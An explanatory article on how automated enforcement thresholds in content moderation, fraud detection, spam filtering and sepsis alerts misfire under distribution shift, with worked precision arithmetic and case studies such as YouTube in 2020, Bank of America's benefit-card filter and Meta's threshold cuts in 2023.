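# Automated enforcement thresholds under distribution shift: how they misfire and what should gate them

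## How automated enforcement turns a score into a penalty

Automated enforcement uses software to decide whether a person or a piece of content has broken a rule, and to act on that decision. Social platforms remove posts and suspend accounts this way, banks freeze payments, and public agencies stop benefits. The software gives each case a numerical score and imposes a penalty when the score reaches a threshold. People choose the threshold using past data. If people's behaviour, the population being checked or the software itself has changed since then, the same threshold can suddenly penalise many people who did nothing wrong.

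### One case, from input to appeal

*SIRF*, a paper by engineers at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), describes a system of this kind that the platform runs. The input is a whole account: its profile, recent posts, comments, devices and any reports against it. An older model does a rough first pass and restricts the accounts it flags. A language model, which the engineers trained on about a hundred platform policies, then reviews those accounts and must return a verdict of risky, benign or borderline within seconds. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the first token (roughly, the first word fragment) of its verdict. If the verdict is "risky" and the score clears a very high threshold, the system automatically escalates its response. If the verdict is "benign" and the score is high enough, the system lifts the restriction. All other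 accounts stay under the original restriction.

Scoring a post and acting on the score are separate steps, often handled by separate software. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech, for example, and a second system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. An operator can therefore make enforcement stricter or more lenient without retraining the model. Mark Zuckerberg announced such a change in January 2025, saying that Meta's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025).

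After a removal, demotion or suspension, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms to give the affected user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The user can then appeal. Under Article 20, in the same text, the platform must reverse a wrong decision without undue delay and may not decide the appeal by software alone. *DSA : Strengthening Platform Moderation* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports a European Commission count of nearly 50 million moderation decisions that platforms have reversed on appeal since 2024.

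### Where the score comes from

Xiaohongshu's score comes from a trained classifier, a model that has learned from many cases labelled as confirmed violations or non-violations. A lot of enforcement uses simpler methods.

A list of rules can also produce a score. OpenSanctions, a project that supplies data and software for checking customers against sanctions lists, offers a matcher that combines many fixed rules into a score, without a learned model of guilt. *Tuning the matching algorithm* explains that similar names and shared identity numbers count towards a match, while conflicting birth dates, countries or addresses count against it. The software then compares the score with a default threshold of 0.7.

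Platforms also match uploads against known harmful material. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) describes computing a "hash", or digital fingerprint, for an image or video and comparing it with the fingerprints of known child abuse material. Because people crop, re-save and screenshot things, platforms also look for near-copies and have to decide how similar a copy must be to count as a match. Meta gives the example of a false health headline, a screenshot of that headline, and a nearly identical image in which two changed words make the headline true. A setting that is too lax misses the screenshot, while one that is too aggressive, by Meta's account, removes millions of innocent posts.

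The fourth source is a match between two databases, such as a bank's customer list and a government's list of sanctioned people. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs a public search tool for its lists, and OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021) explains that the tool compares names by spelling and by sound. A score of 100 means the names match exactly, though the customer may still not be the person on the list, since people share names. Lower scores are potential matches. The user sets the threshold with a slider, and OFAC recommends no particular value. An agency that compares tax records with benefit claims must similarly choose how large a discrepancy should trigger action.

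### Counting the errors

Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts and 1% of them break the rules. That 1% is the base rate of violations. The system flags 90% of the violators and 0.1% of the innocent accounts. Each innocent account it flags is a false positive, and 0.1% is the false-positive rate.

| | Violators | Innocent | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90,000 | 9,900 | 99,900 |
| Not flagged | 10,000 | 9,890,100 | 9,900,100 |
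| All | 100,000 | 9,900,000 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations, here 90,000 out of 99,900, or about 90%. So a system that errs on only one innocent account in a thousand still produces a list on which one name in ten is wrong. The reason is that there are 99 innocent accounts for every guilty one. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $r$ the share of violators caught and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

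$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

and a small $\pi$ gives the innocent term a great deal of weight. Real base rates can be lower than 1%. Google estimates that 0.14–0.15% of YouTube views in the second quarter of 2025 went to videos that broke its rules, although that figure leaves out spam and counts views, so it is only a rough guide to the share among uploads.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for either measure. The system in the table classifies 99.8% of accounts correctly, but a system that flagged nobody would still classify 99% correctly. Google reports that automated moderation on Maps was 88% accurate in the first half of 2025, but this is the share of correct decisions in a random sample of all contributions, so it doesn't show how many removals were mistakes. By contrast, Google reports a typical precision of roughly 99% for its web-spam filters, which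 means that about 1% of what they flag is flagged by mistake.

Even very precise enforcement wrongly penalizes many people. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, point out that one million removals at 99% precision imply about 10,000 wrongful ones, and that slipping to 98% doubles the number. They call the tolerated share of errors an error budget. By "wrongful" they mean contrary to the platform's own policy, which is narrower than unfair. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. For the previous half-year, TikTok reported that 97.6% of automated decisions were confirmed as correct. If that rate still held, about 2.3 million of the automated removals were mistakes.

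### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold spares innocent people and lets more violators through. Lowering it does the reverse. The standard way to settle the trade is to put a cost on each kind of error. Take a case with probability $p$ of being a violation. If the operator penalises it, the decision is wrong with probability $1-p$, at a cost $C_{FP}$ (a wrongful penalty). If the operator leaves it alone, the decision is wrong with probability $p$, at a cost $C_{FN}$ (a missed violation). Assuming that correct decisions cost nothing, the penalty is the cheaper choice when $(1-p)\,C_{FP} \le p\,C_{FN}$, which rearranges to

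$$p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

The rule goes back to Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If a wrongful suspension is nine times as bad as a missed violator, the threshold is 0.9. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5. (Adding human review as a third option changes the sums.)

The threshold can also be surprisingly low. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, includes a lending example in which accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as turning away a good one. Under the rule, the lender should refuse anyone with at least a one-in-six chance of being a bad borrower. Five of every six people refused right at that threshold are good borrowers, and refusing them is the correct policy given the lender's cost figures. But the lender chose those figures, and the refused borrower bears much of the cost, so an operator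 that counts only its own losses will set $C_{FP}$ too low.

The rule also assumes that scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of cases scored 0.9 are violations. Many systems' scores aren't. Wu and colleagues found that training their model on platform policy helped it catch more risky accounts at high precision but made its scores less well calibrated. The average gap between the model's confidence and how often it was right grew from 0.128 to 0.176. They don't regard this as a problem, because they only need riskier accounts to score higher than safer ones. With a good ranking and a set of labelled cases, an operator can lower the threshold until precision falls to a chosen floor. At a floor of 95%, their model caught 71.3% of the risky accounts in the main test. *DACTYL* (2025), a study of detectors for AI-written text, uses a precision floor in the same way for student essays.

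A precision floor is easier to apply than the cost rule but slightly more dangerous, because precision is an average over everything the system flags. A batch that is 95% correct overall can include cases just above the threshold that are almost as likely to be wrong as right, and the average won't reveal them if thousands of other cases are near-certain. Under the cost rule, the system evaluates each case on its own probability.

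Some operators may prefer to cap the error rates. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026), a study of hate-speech filtering in mixed-language text, picks thresholds that send as few posts as possible to human review while letting through at most 5% of hateful posts and flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. Such caps can be judged only alongside the base rate. On the 10 million accounts above, a 10% false-positive rate would flag 990,000 innocent people, and precision would be about 8%.

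However the operator sets the threshold, the evidence for it comes from past cases. Distribution shift is any difference between those cases and the ones the threshold is now applied to, whether in what the cases look like, what share of them are violations, or what the same evidence implies. The difference can be as ordinary as a change in the share of risky accounts. In the main Xiaohongshu test sample, 596 of the 1,000 accounts were risky. Operators shouldn't expect 95% precision from the same threshold in a population where 1% of accounts are risky.

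### Why operators automate, and what they take on

The first reason platforms automate enforcement is volume. People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) says it is impossible for thousands of reviewers to look at them all. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU in its latest update, and its removals there come to roughly 150 per moderator per day, weekends included. Moderators could perhaps handle that many, but they would first have to find the violations. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* puts removals at about 0.5% of uploads worldwide. If the EU share is similar, checking every upload by hand would mean some 30,000 videos per moderator per day.

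Speed is the other reason to automate enforcement. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of the moderation data that platforms file under the DSA, found that automation was associated with faster, more uniform enforcement and manual moderation with longer delays. Delay also causes harm, since a scam keeps reaching victims while it waits for review, and a stolen payment may be gone by the time a person looks at it. Holding back is therefore not always the cautious choice, which is why the calculation includes $C_{FN}$.

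A wrong enforcement decision can do more harm than a bad film recommendation because it can cut somebody off from their customers or their money, and that person had no say in how much risk of it was acceptable. Xiaohongshu's experience gives some idea of how many people a working system can wrongly penalise. When Wu and colleagues added their model as a second check on account freezes, wrongful freezes fell by about 70%, and the check released on the order of a million users in total. The company withholds the absolute volumes, so the true error rate before the change is unknown. But in a randomised comparison, weekly activity was significantly higher in the group with the second check, so many of the frozen accounts had evidently belonged to ordinary active users.

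Automated enforcement also repeats its errors. When one moderator misreads a policy, another may still get the same cases right, but software that applies the policy wrongly gets every such case wrong across the whole platform until someone stops it. The 9,900 innocent accounts in the worked example could all belong to people who did the same harmless thing in the same week.

For this reason operators put gates around the threshold. A gate is any check that must be passed before a penalty takes effect or continues. Gates include tests before launch, monitors for distribution shift, circuit breakers that halt a rule when its behaviour leaves set limits, caps on the number of penalties, staged release, abstention on uncertain cases, escalation to a human reviewer or a second model, and reversible penalties with notice and appeal. Most large operators use several at once. Meta is moving towards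 enforcement led by more advanced AI. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) promises accuracy benchmarks that every model must meet before deployment, continuous monitoring afterwards, and a human to make the final decision when someone appeals against the loss of an account.

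## Why a threshold that worked stops working when conditions change

Distribution shift has three main forms, and real events tend to mix them. Let $Y$ be whether a case is a violation and $X$ be everything the system can observe about it. In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the base rate $P(Y)$ changes, but violators still look the way they did, and so do innocent people. In covariate shift, the inputs $P(X)$ change because people behave differently or different people turn up, but the same evidence still implies the same chance of a violation. In concept shift, the chance of a violation given the same evidence, $P(Y \mid X)$, changes. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, lists the same three forms and adds a fourth group for everything else.

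### What each change does to precision

The example platform from earlier has 10 million accounts, 100,000 of them violators. Its system catches 90% of violators and flags 0.1% of innocent accounts, so it makes 99,900 flags, about 90% of which are right.

Suppose a large spam ring shuts down and honest newcomers replace its accounts, so that violators fall from 1% to 0.1% of 10 million accounts. The system catches 9,000 of the 10,000 remaining violators and flags 9,990 innocent accounts, compared with 9,900 before. It still flags 0.1% of innocent accounts, but total flags fall to 18,990 and the share of them that are correct drops from about 90% to about 47%. Even if the operator could defend permanently suspending flagged accounts before, it probably can't now that slightly more than half of them are innocent.

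Precision can also fall when the base rate stays at 1% but innocent people change their habits. If millions of them start logging in from unfamiliar places, for example, the false-positive rate might rise from 0.1% to 1%. The system would still catch 90,000 violators, but it would also flag 99,000 innocent accounts, so precision would drop to about 48% across 189,000 flags. That is almost the same precision as after the spam ring closed, but with ten times as many innocent people flagged.

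A rule change can do similar damage even if every score stays the same. If the platform starts to permit what half of the caught violators were doing, and nobody retrains the model, it still makes the same 99,900 flags, but only 45,000 of them are now violations. Labels can also drift without a rule change. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) points out that documented diagnoses of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rose measurably because hospitals are reimbursed differently for sepsis than for other causes of death.

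| Change | Flags | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99,900 | 9,900 | 90% |
| Violators fall to 0.1% | 18,990 | 9,990 | 47% |
| False-positive rate rises to 1% | 189,000 | 99,000 | 48% |
| New rule permits half of what the system catches | 99,900 | 54,900 | 45% |

An operator that watches only the number of flags will spot the change in innocent people's habits quickly, because flags nearly double. It will see nothing when the rule changes. When violators disappear it will see flags fall by four-fifths, and will likely read that as success. (Statistical tests on inputs and scores can pick up some of what a simple count misses.)

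A threshold can keep working when people's habits change. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, calls covariate shift "rather benign in principle". If the scores are true probabilities and the evidence still means what it used to, every case scored above 0.9 has at least a 90% chance of being a violation, however many such cases arrive, so precision can't fall below 90%. If precision does drop to 48% at that threshold, either innocent people have taken up behaviour that used to set violators apart, in which case $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed too, or the scores were never right for a kind of case that the model had rarely seen. *Shift Happens* makes the second point, that covariate shift can hurt any classifier that wasn't already optimal.

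### Correcting the scores for a new base rate

A pure change in the base rate has a simple repair. It is easiest to see in odds, which are the probability of a violation divided by the probability of innocence. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid Y=1)}{P(x\mid Y=0)} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first factor on the right measures how much more typical the evidence $x$ is of violators than of innocent people. Under label shift it stays the same, and only the prior odds $\pi/(1-\pi)$ move. If the new base rate is $\pi'$, then

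$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

When violators fall from 1% to 0.1%, the multiplier is $(0.001/0.999)/(0.01/0.99)$, or about 0.099. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9. Multiplying gives new odds of 0.892, which convert to a probability of $0.892/1.892$, or about 0.47. An operator that still wants a 90% chance of guilt before it acts would have to raise its threshold on the old scores to about 0.989 and would catch fewer violators. Tasche credits the general formula to Saerens and colleagues (2002) and notes that it is popular in credit-risk work, where lenders carry default probabilities from one period into another.

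The correction requires calibrated scores, but *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) warns that classifiers are often over-confident and need calibrating first. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows algebraically that after correction to the new base rate, an error in the log-odds stays exactly the same size, though the error in probability may grow or shrink. For example, if the model gives 0.90 when the true probability is 0.80, after the correction it gives 0.47 when the true probability is 0.28, and the gap widens from 10 points to 19.

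The operator also has to know the new base rate, and the labels that would reveal it arrive late or never. Tasche explains that even when the new base rate is known, there is more than one way to transform the old scores so that their average matches it, and the right one depends on the kind of shift.

The correction is invalid when violators or innocent people have themselves changed, and using it then can make things worse. On the platform where innocent people's habits push flags up to 189,000, an operator that assumes label shift will calculate that a base rate of about 2% explains those flags at the old error rates. It will conclude that violators have doubled and raise a score of 0.90 to about 0.95, when more than half of its flags are wrong.

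Tasche gives a check that catches some of these mistakes. It uses the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violator scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent case. Label shift does not change the AUC, so if the AUC implied by the corrected scores on the new cases differs from the original, the operator can rule out label shift. If the two match, label shift is possible but not proven.

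### How offenders adapt

Offenders have a reason to find out where a threshold lies. Someone who runs a hundred fake accounts can vary how the accounts behave, see which ones the platform suspends, and keep the rest just below the threshold. Innocent people mostly have no reason to look for the threshold, and those near it don't know that they are.

Successful evasion is hard to tell from a real drop in violations. If half of the violators that the example system used to catch learn to stay under the threshold, flags fall from 99,900 to 54,900. Flags would fall to the same number if half of all violators left the platform. The natural response to evasion is to lower the threshold, but this harms innocent users, because offenders who hide well behave much as they do. In *Cybercriminals adapt to coronavirus faster than the A.I. cops hunting them* (Kahn, 2020), an executive at the fraud-software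 company Feedzai describes "sugar and rice" fraud. Thieves who had used stolen cards for expensive goods such as airline tickets switched to groceries during the first lockdowns, since groceries were less likely to stand out. A bank can only catch this by growing more suspicious of grocery shopping. In the same article, the technology chief of the security company Avast says that attackers may set off false alarms on purpose before an attack, so that analysts learn to ignore the alerts or relax their defences.

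Models that update themselves can recover part of the loss. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) compared a fixed model with one that refreshed its measures of risk over sliding windows of four and eight weeks, using purchases at two of Microsoft's business partners. During an attack in 2017, the updating model caught fraudulent purchases that the fixed one missed. In ordinary conditions at one partner, the gain was mostly that fewer honest customers were wrongly flagged. The updating model's false-positive rate was about 20% lower when both models were set to catch 84.4% of fraud, but it caught only about 2% more fraud when both were set to flag 0.5% of legitimate purchases.

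### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

One of the better-measured examples comes from medicine, where the system alerts a nurse rather than closing an account. The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial system that many US hospitals use, scores patients from 0 to 100. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes the score as the percentage chance that a patient will develop sepsis within six hours. Michigan's hospital alerts staff at a score of 6, and many others use 5 or 6. If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 6 makes sense when missing a case is about 16 times as bad as a needless alert.

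*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) collected scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020 and lined them up by the date of the first COVID-19 case. It applied a threshold of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients, and 953 (9%) triggered an alert on a given day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients, and 1,363 (21%) triggered an alert. Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%.

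Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and should have triggered more alerts per patient. But the cancellations can't explain the whole increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients would be a rate of only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day came from people who were newly very ill, or from people whose COVID-19 symptoms the model misclassified as sepsis. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, so their data can't separate the two.

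The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses reported that there were far too many. In a letter published a few months before the study, Finlayson and colleagues made a stronger claim, describing "spurious alerting" and saying that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the letter and worked on the later study, chaired the committee that decided to pause the alerts. The letter gives no count of false alerts, so the study's more cautious reading is safer.

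The pause was arguably right either way. Wong and colleagues note that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short, and that hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis, so those responses may not suit COVID-19 patients. They don't report how many sepsis cases went unnoticed during the pause. Hospitals may not have lost much by pausing the model. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites an earlier evaluation at a large academic hospital in which the model had an AUC of 0.63 (0.5 is guessing) and missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis.

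Researchers can count false alarms directly when they have confirmed diagnoses. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a different sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010, on patients from 2017–2019, with the threshold fixed at a 10% risk. Out of every 100 patients, about 89 did not have sepsis, and the model wrongly flagged seven more of them than it would have in its original period. It also missed one more of the 11 who did. COVID-19 can't explain the difference because both groups predate its spread.

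### The SpamAssassin date rule

SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, adds up points from many rules and by default treats a message as spam at a total of 5.0. One rule, apparently meant to catch messages dated in the future, looked for any year from 2010 onwards. On 1 January 2010 it began to match nearly all mail. O'Shea (2010) told users in the project's notice, *Apache SpamAssassin Y2K10 Rule Bug*, that the rule would add as many as 3.6 points to most messages and that they should update immediately.

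The penalty depended on which other tests a mail server was running. *Y2K10 spamassassin bug, 2010 year mails discared as spam* (Romero, 2010) lists the four possible values, from 2.075 to 3.554. At the highest value, an ordinary message needed only about 1.4 more points to count as spam. *SAY2K10 Doh* (jmason.ie, 2010), a post by the developer responsible for the fix, puts the false-positive rate at 2% during the first 13 hours of the year.

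The 2% figure is surprisingly low for a rule that penalised nearly every message, but most legitimate mail had so few points from other rules that even a large addition left it under 5.0. The messages harmed were those that had already scored a little below the threshold. The damage from any sudden shift in scores likewise depends on how many innocent cases are close enough to the threshold to be pushed over it. Setting a higher threshold would have helped. Apache SpamAssassin's official documentation, *Mail::SpamAssassin::Conf*, calls 5.0 "quite aggressive" and suggests 8.0 or 10.0 for internet providers. It also advises against deleting suspected spam automatically, so users who followed that advice could recover their mail from a spam folder.

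The change of year triggered this episode, but the fault was in the software, and somebody had noticed it more than a year earlier. The developer corrected the development version but forgot to copy the correction into the stable release that people were using. An automatic scoring procedure had set the rule's weight, and the rule must have looked excellent on mail from before 2010, because hardly any legitimate message carried a date that triggered it. A test message with the next year's date would have exposed the fault, which no amount of testing on old mail could have done.

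### Card-fraud models in spring 2020

The first lockdowns should have severely tested software that looks for unusual spending, and the trade press soon reported that it was failing. Central Banking's *Covid-19 frazzles AI fraud systems* described machine-learning systems producing false positives as customers changed their habits. Kahn reported that security experts also feared the software would block legitimate purchases and overwhelm the analysts who check its alerts. Visa's *How fraud is shifting and how to respond*, a 2020 paper from the card network's consulting arm, argued that almost all spending had become out-of-pattern and so false positives "inevitably" spiked.

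*New Behaviors Derail Old Training*, a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the fraud-detection vendor Featurespace had to revise its models because surges in demand for things like power tools and gardening supplies had been triggering alerts. In late 2020, according to Law360, more than 60% of executives interviewed at 110 banks had seen more false positives since the pandemic began. Law360 links these to banks filing more reports of suspicious activity out of caution, which is a different problem from a card model declining legitimate purchases. This appears to be the survey that FICO, which sells fraud software, commissioned and that Infosecurity Magazine covered in *#COVID19 Fraud Surge Threatens to Overwhelm Banks*.

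Feedzai, by contrast, reported almost three months into the crisis that it had not changed its thresholds, that alert rates had "stayed flat" and that its models were detecting as much fraud as before. Its explanation is plausible. The models compare each customer with his or her own history, their training data already included rushes such as Black Friday, and during a lockdown customers mostly did less of their usual spending. The models also tend to give low fraud scores to anything unfamiliar, since most transactions are honest. A Mastercard executive similarly told Kahn that people had moved online, but that what they bought, the brands they chose and the amounts they spent hadn't changed very dramatically.

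A flat alert rate doesn't show that the alerts were correct. In the running example, suppose violators fall to 0.5% of accounts while the false-positive rate rises to about 0.55%. The system still makes 99,900 flags, as before, but precision has halved to 45%. Feedzai's claim that fraud detection was unchanged would help rule this out if it came with figures. Feedzai also describes both a flat alert *rate* and a very stable *number* of alerts, but transactions had fallen steeply, so both can't be true of the same period. If the number of alerts, the amount of fraud and the share caught all held steady, as Feedzai reports, then the same number of false alerts fell on fewer honest payments, and the false-positive rate went up.

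None of the press reports gives the share of legitimate payments that a bank blocked before and after March 2020 either, and that is the one figure that would settle the dispute. Visa deduced its "inevitably" from how the tools work, and most of the people quoted on either side had a commercial interest.

*Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest thing to an independent measurement, using online card payments from a large French bank. The researchers trained a standard model on payments from 2018 in two countries, then tested it on other payments from 2018 and on payments from 2020. In each test they let the model flag exactly as many payments as there were frauds. Precision, the share of flagged payments that were fraudulent, was about 22% in one country and 17% in the other on the 2018 payments,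 and below 1% in both on the 2020 payments. The performance of methods that learn only what normal payments look like fell less between the two years, but it was very poor even in 2018.

Thimonier and colleagues set the threshold afresh for each test, so their result doesn't show how many more of its customers' payments a bank with a fixed threshold would have declined. The 2018 and 2020 payments came from two separate datasets, and differences between them may explain some of the drop. The drop also combines the effect of the lockdowns with that of two years of adaptation by fraudsters. Thimonier and colleagues recommend retraining the model, and a bank would normally have done so by then. Feedzai's chief science officer told Kahn that five days of a large national bank's transactions are enough to train a good model. But many cardholders probably take longer than five days to notice and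 report a theft, so some of the fraud in such a recent sample would still be labeled as honest payments.

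## Crises in which operators lowered thresholds or dropped human review

An operator's response to a shift can also cause harm. When cases surge or reviewers are unavailable, an operator may let its software act without human review, or on weaker evidence than before. YouTube did this in the spring of 2020, Bank of America that autumn, and Meta in October 2023. All three made the change deliberately, unlike cases in which a model goes out of date unnoticed.

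Dropping human review makes penalties easier to trigger even if the threshold stays the same. If missing a violation is ten times as bad as having a person check a video, it makes sense to send reviewers every video with at least a one-in-ten chance of breaking the rules, because a false positive wastes only a few minutes of their time. If the operator then drops review and the software removes all of those videos automatically, nine out of ten videos right at the threshold will be removed by mistake.

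### YouTube, April to June 2020

YouTube normally relies on software to flag suspicious videos and on people to judge them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), its reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. When the pandemic greatly reduced the number of reviewers who could work, YouTube let the software remove videos that no person had seen, knowing that some of them would not break its rules. Limiting enforcement to what the remaining staff could check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. YouTube also accepted lower accuracy in sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety.

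TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives most of the figures for the two quarters:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 40,000 (25% of appeals) | 161,000 (50% of appeals) |

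The 161,000 reinstated videos are 1.4% of the 11.4 million removed. That is a minimum for the share removed by mistake, because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and mistakes that nobody appealed aren't counted. The 50% success rate of appeals is likely too high for removals as a whole, since creators with a good case are more likely to appeal. The true error rate is somewhere between 1.4% and 50%.

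YouTube softened the penalty for videos removed without human review. A removal normally brings a strike, which counts towards suspending the creator's channel, but YouTube withheld strikes for these videos unless it had very high confidence that they broke the rules. In effect, it used a low threshold for taking down a video and a much higher one for punishing the person who posted it. This protected people's channels, but it may also have reduced appeals, since a creator who loses one old video but gets no strike has less reason to appeal.

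YouTube also assigned extra staff to appeals, and as reviewers returned to work it sent them first to the areas where they would make the most difference. Reviewers' decisions also train the software, so while they were away YouTube was losing training labels at the time it relied on the software most.

### Bank of America, September 2020 to June 2021

Bank of America had contracts with 12 US states to pay unemployment and other benefits onto prepaid cards. Unemployment reached 14.7% in April 2020, and millions of people applied for benefits, as did many criminals. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which later penalised the bank, acknowledged two kinds of fraud in *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*. Identity thieves targeted people entitled to benefits, and criminals who had obtained benefits filed false reports of theft to get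 more money. In both cases, the bank received the same complaint from a cardholder, who said they had not made a transaction.

US law requires a bank to investigate such a complaint. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) describes how Bank of America's staff did this until late September 2020. They might compare the place of the transaction with the customer's home and habits, look at cash-machine camera footage, or contact the customer. Complaints surged over the summer, and on 28 September the bank introduced an automated fraud filter that denied a complaint and froze the customer's account if the complaint met any one of three indicators. The CFPB did not publish the indicators, but it called them "a simple set of flags". A simple test is poorly suited to this job because a real victim's account may well look suspicious when a thief has been using it.

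The bank's reason was volume. In an internal presentation that September, it acknowledged that identifying fraudulent accounts would require a detailed review of each one, which it called "unmanageable". The CFPB concluded that the bank knew or should have known that the filter would reject some honest complaints and freeze some honest people's accounts.

The number of people the filter wrongly denied is hard to determine. The bank relied on the filter alone to deny complaints from more than 100,000 cardholders, but some of those complaints were surely false. The CFPB found that the filter wrongly denied tens of thousands of people in California. Nationally, the agency counted about 188,000 denied complaints from people the filter had wrongly refused, but one person can file several complaints, so the number of people may be lower. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

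In late September or early October, the bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 complaints from Californians that it had already investigated and paid, and it took the money back. This is hard to defend even on the bank's own reasoning about volume, because staff had already investigated these complaints and the bank let a cruder test overrule their findings. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only for customers who asked it to reconsider.

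From 4 October to 2 December, a technical fault kept flagged accounts from freezing as intended, though the filter went on denying complaints. After discovering the fault, the bank froze the accounts on about 17 December, except those of customers who had a request for reconsideration pending or whose denials it had already reversed. The delay had given the bank a chance to reconsider, and it knew by then that the filter had wrongly denied some complaints, but it still froze the accounts of customers who hadn't asked for reconsideration.

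Customers with frozen accounts could not spend the benefits already in them or receive new ones. Some went months without benefits, and some faced eviction or had their cars repossessed. In California, the bank's denial letters did not mention the freeze. The bank began sending a separate letter about it only in December, and not to everyone. To get their money back, Californians generally had to prove their identity to the state's employment department, which in August 2020 was resolving 1% of its incoming calls. The only exception was for people whose hardship complaints reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press. The bank had met with the department dozens of times in the summer of 2020 but hadn't told it about the filter.

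The bank undid the policy in stages. On 18 March 2021 it began blocking cards instead of freezing accounts. A block still stopped all spending, but customers could have it lifted by proving their identity to the bank itself. On 8 June it stopped denying complaints solely because of the filter's result. In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined it another $125 million. The CFPB also ordered compensation, which it expected to total hundreds of millions of dollars, and barred the bank from denying these complaints or freezing these accounts solely because of an automated filter.

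### Meta, October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza, violent and graphic posts surged on Facebook and Instagram. Meta responded by lowering the confidence its software needed to remove a post automatically. The change covered content from Israel and Gaza in every language, under Meta's policies on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement, and bullying and harassment. The main account comes from the Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta. According to the Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, Meta said it made the change for safety, to catch harmful posts that might otherwise get through, including where human reviewers were in short supply. The lower threshold would also remove more innocent posts.

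The threshold values reported in the press applied to hiding comments and came from a single *Wall Street Journal* article. One of its reporters reproduces the opening in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Newley, 2023), which describes Meta turning up its filters across the region and then again for the Palestinian territories alone. US senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the numbers in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg. Meta normally hid a comment as hateful when its software was 80% certain it broke the rules. It cut this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and later to 25% for the Palestinian territories. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports Meta's explanation that more of the comments from Palestinians broke the rules.

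If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 80% makes sense when wrongly hiding a comment is four times as bad as leaving a hateful one up, and a threshold of 25% makes sense when it is only a third as bad. Meta's explanation suggests another defence, that violations had become more common among Palestinian comments. If nothing else had changed, the old scores would then be too low, and a comment that scored 25% might be 80% likely to break the rules. But that would require a twelvefold rise in the odds of a violation. Newley and his colleagues also reported that Meta's tools had performed poorly on Palestinian Arabic, so the scores may already have been unreliable for that dialect.

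The Oversight Board reviewed two removals. In one, an Instagram user posted a video in the second week of November that appeared to show the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza City, with dead or injured people, including children, on the ground. Meta's software removed the video, then rejected the user's appeal because it had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. After the Board selected the case, Meta decided that the video was borderline at most and should have stayed up behind a warning screen, because the user had posted it to raise awareness.

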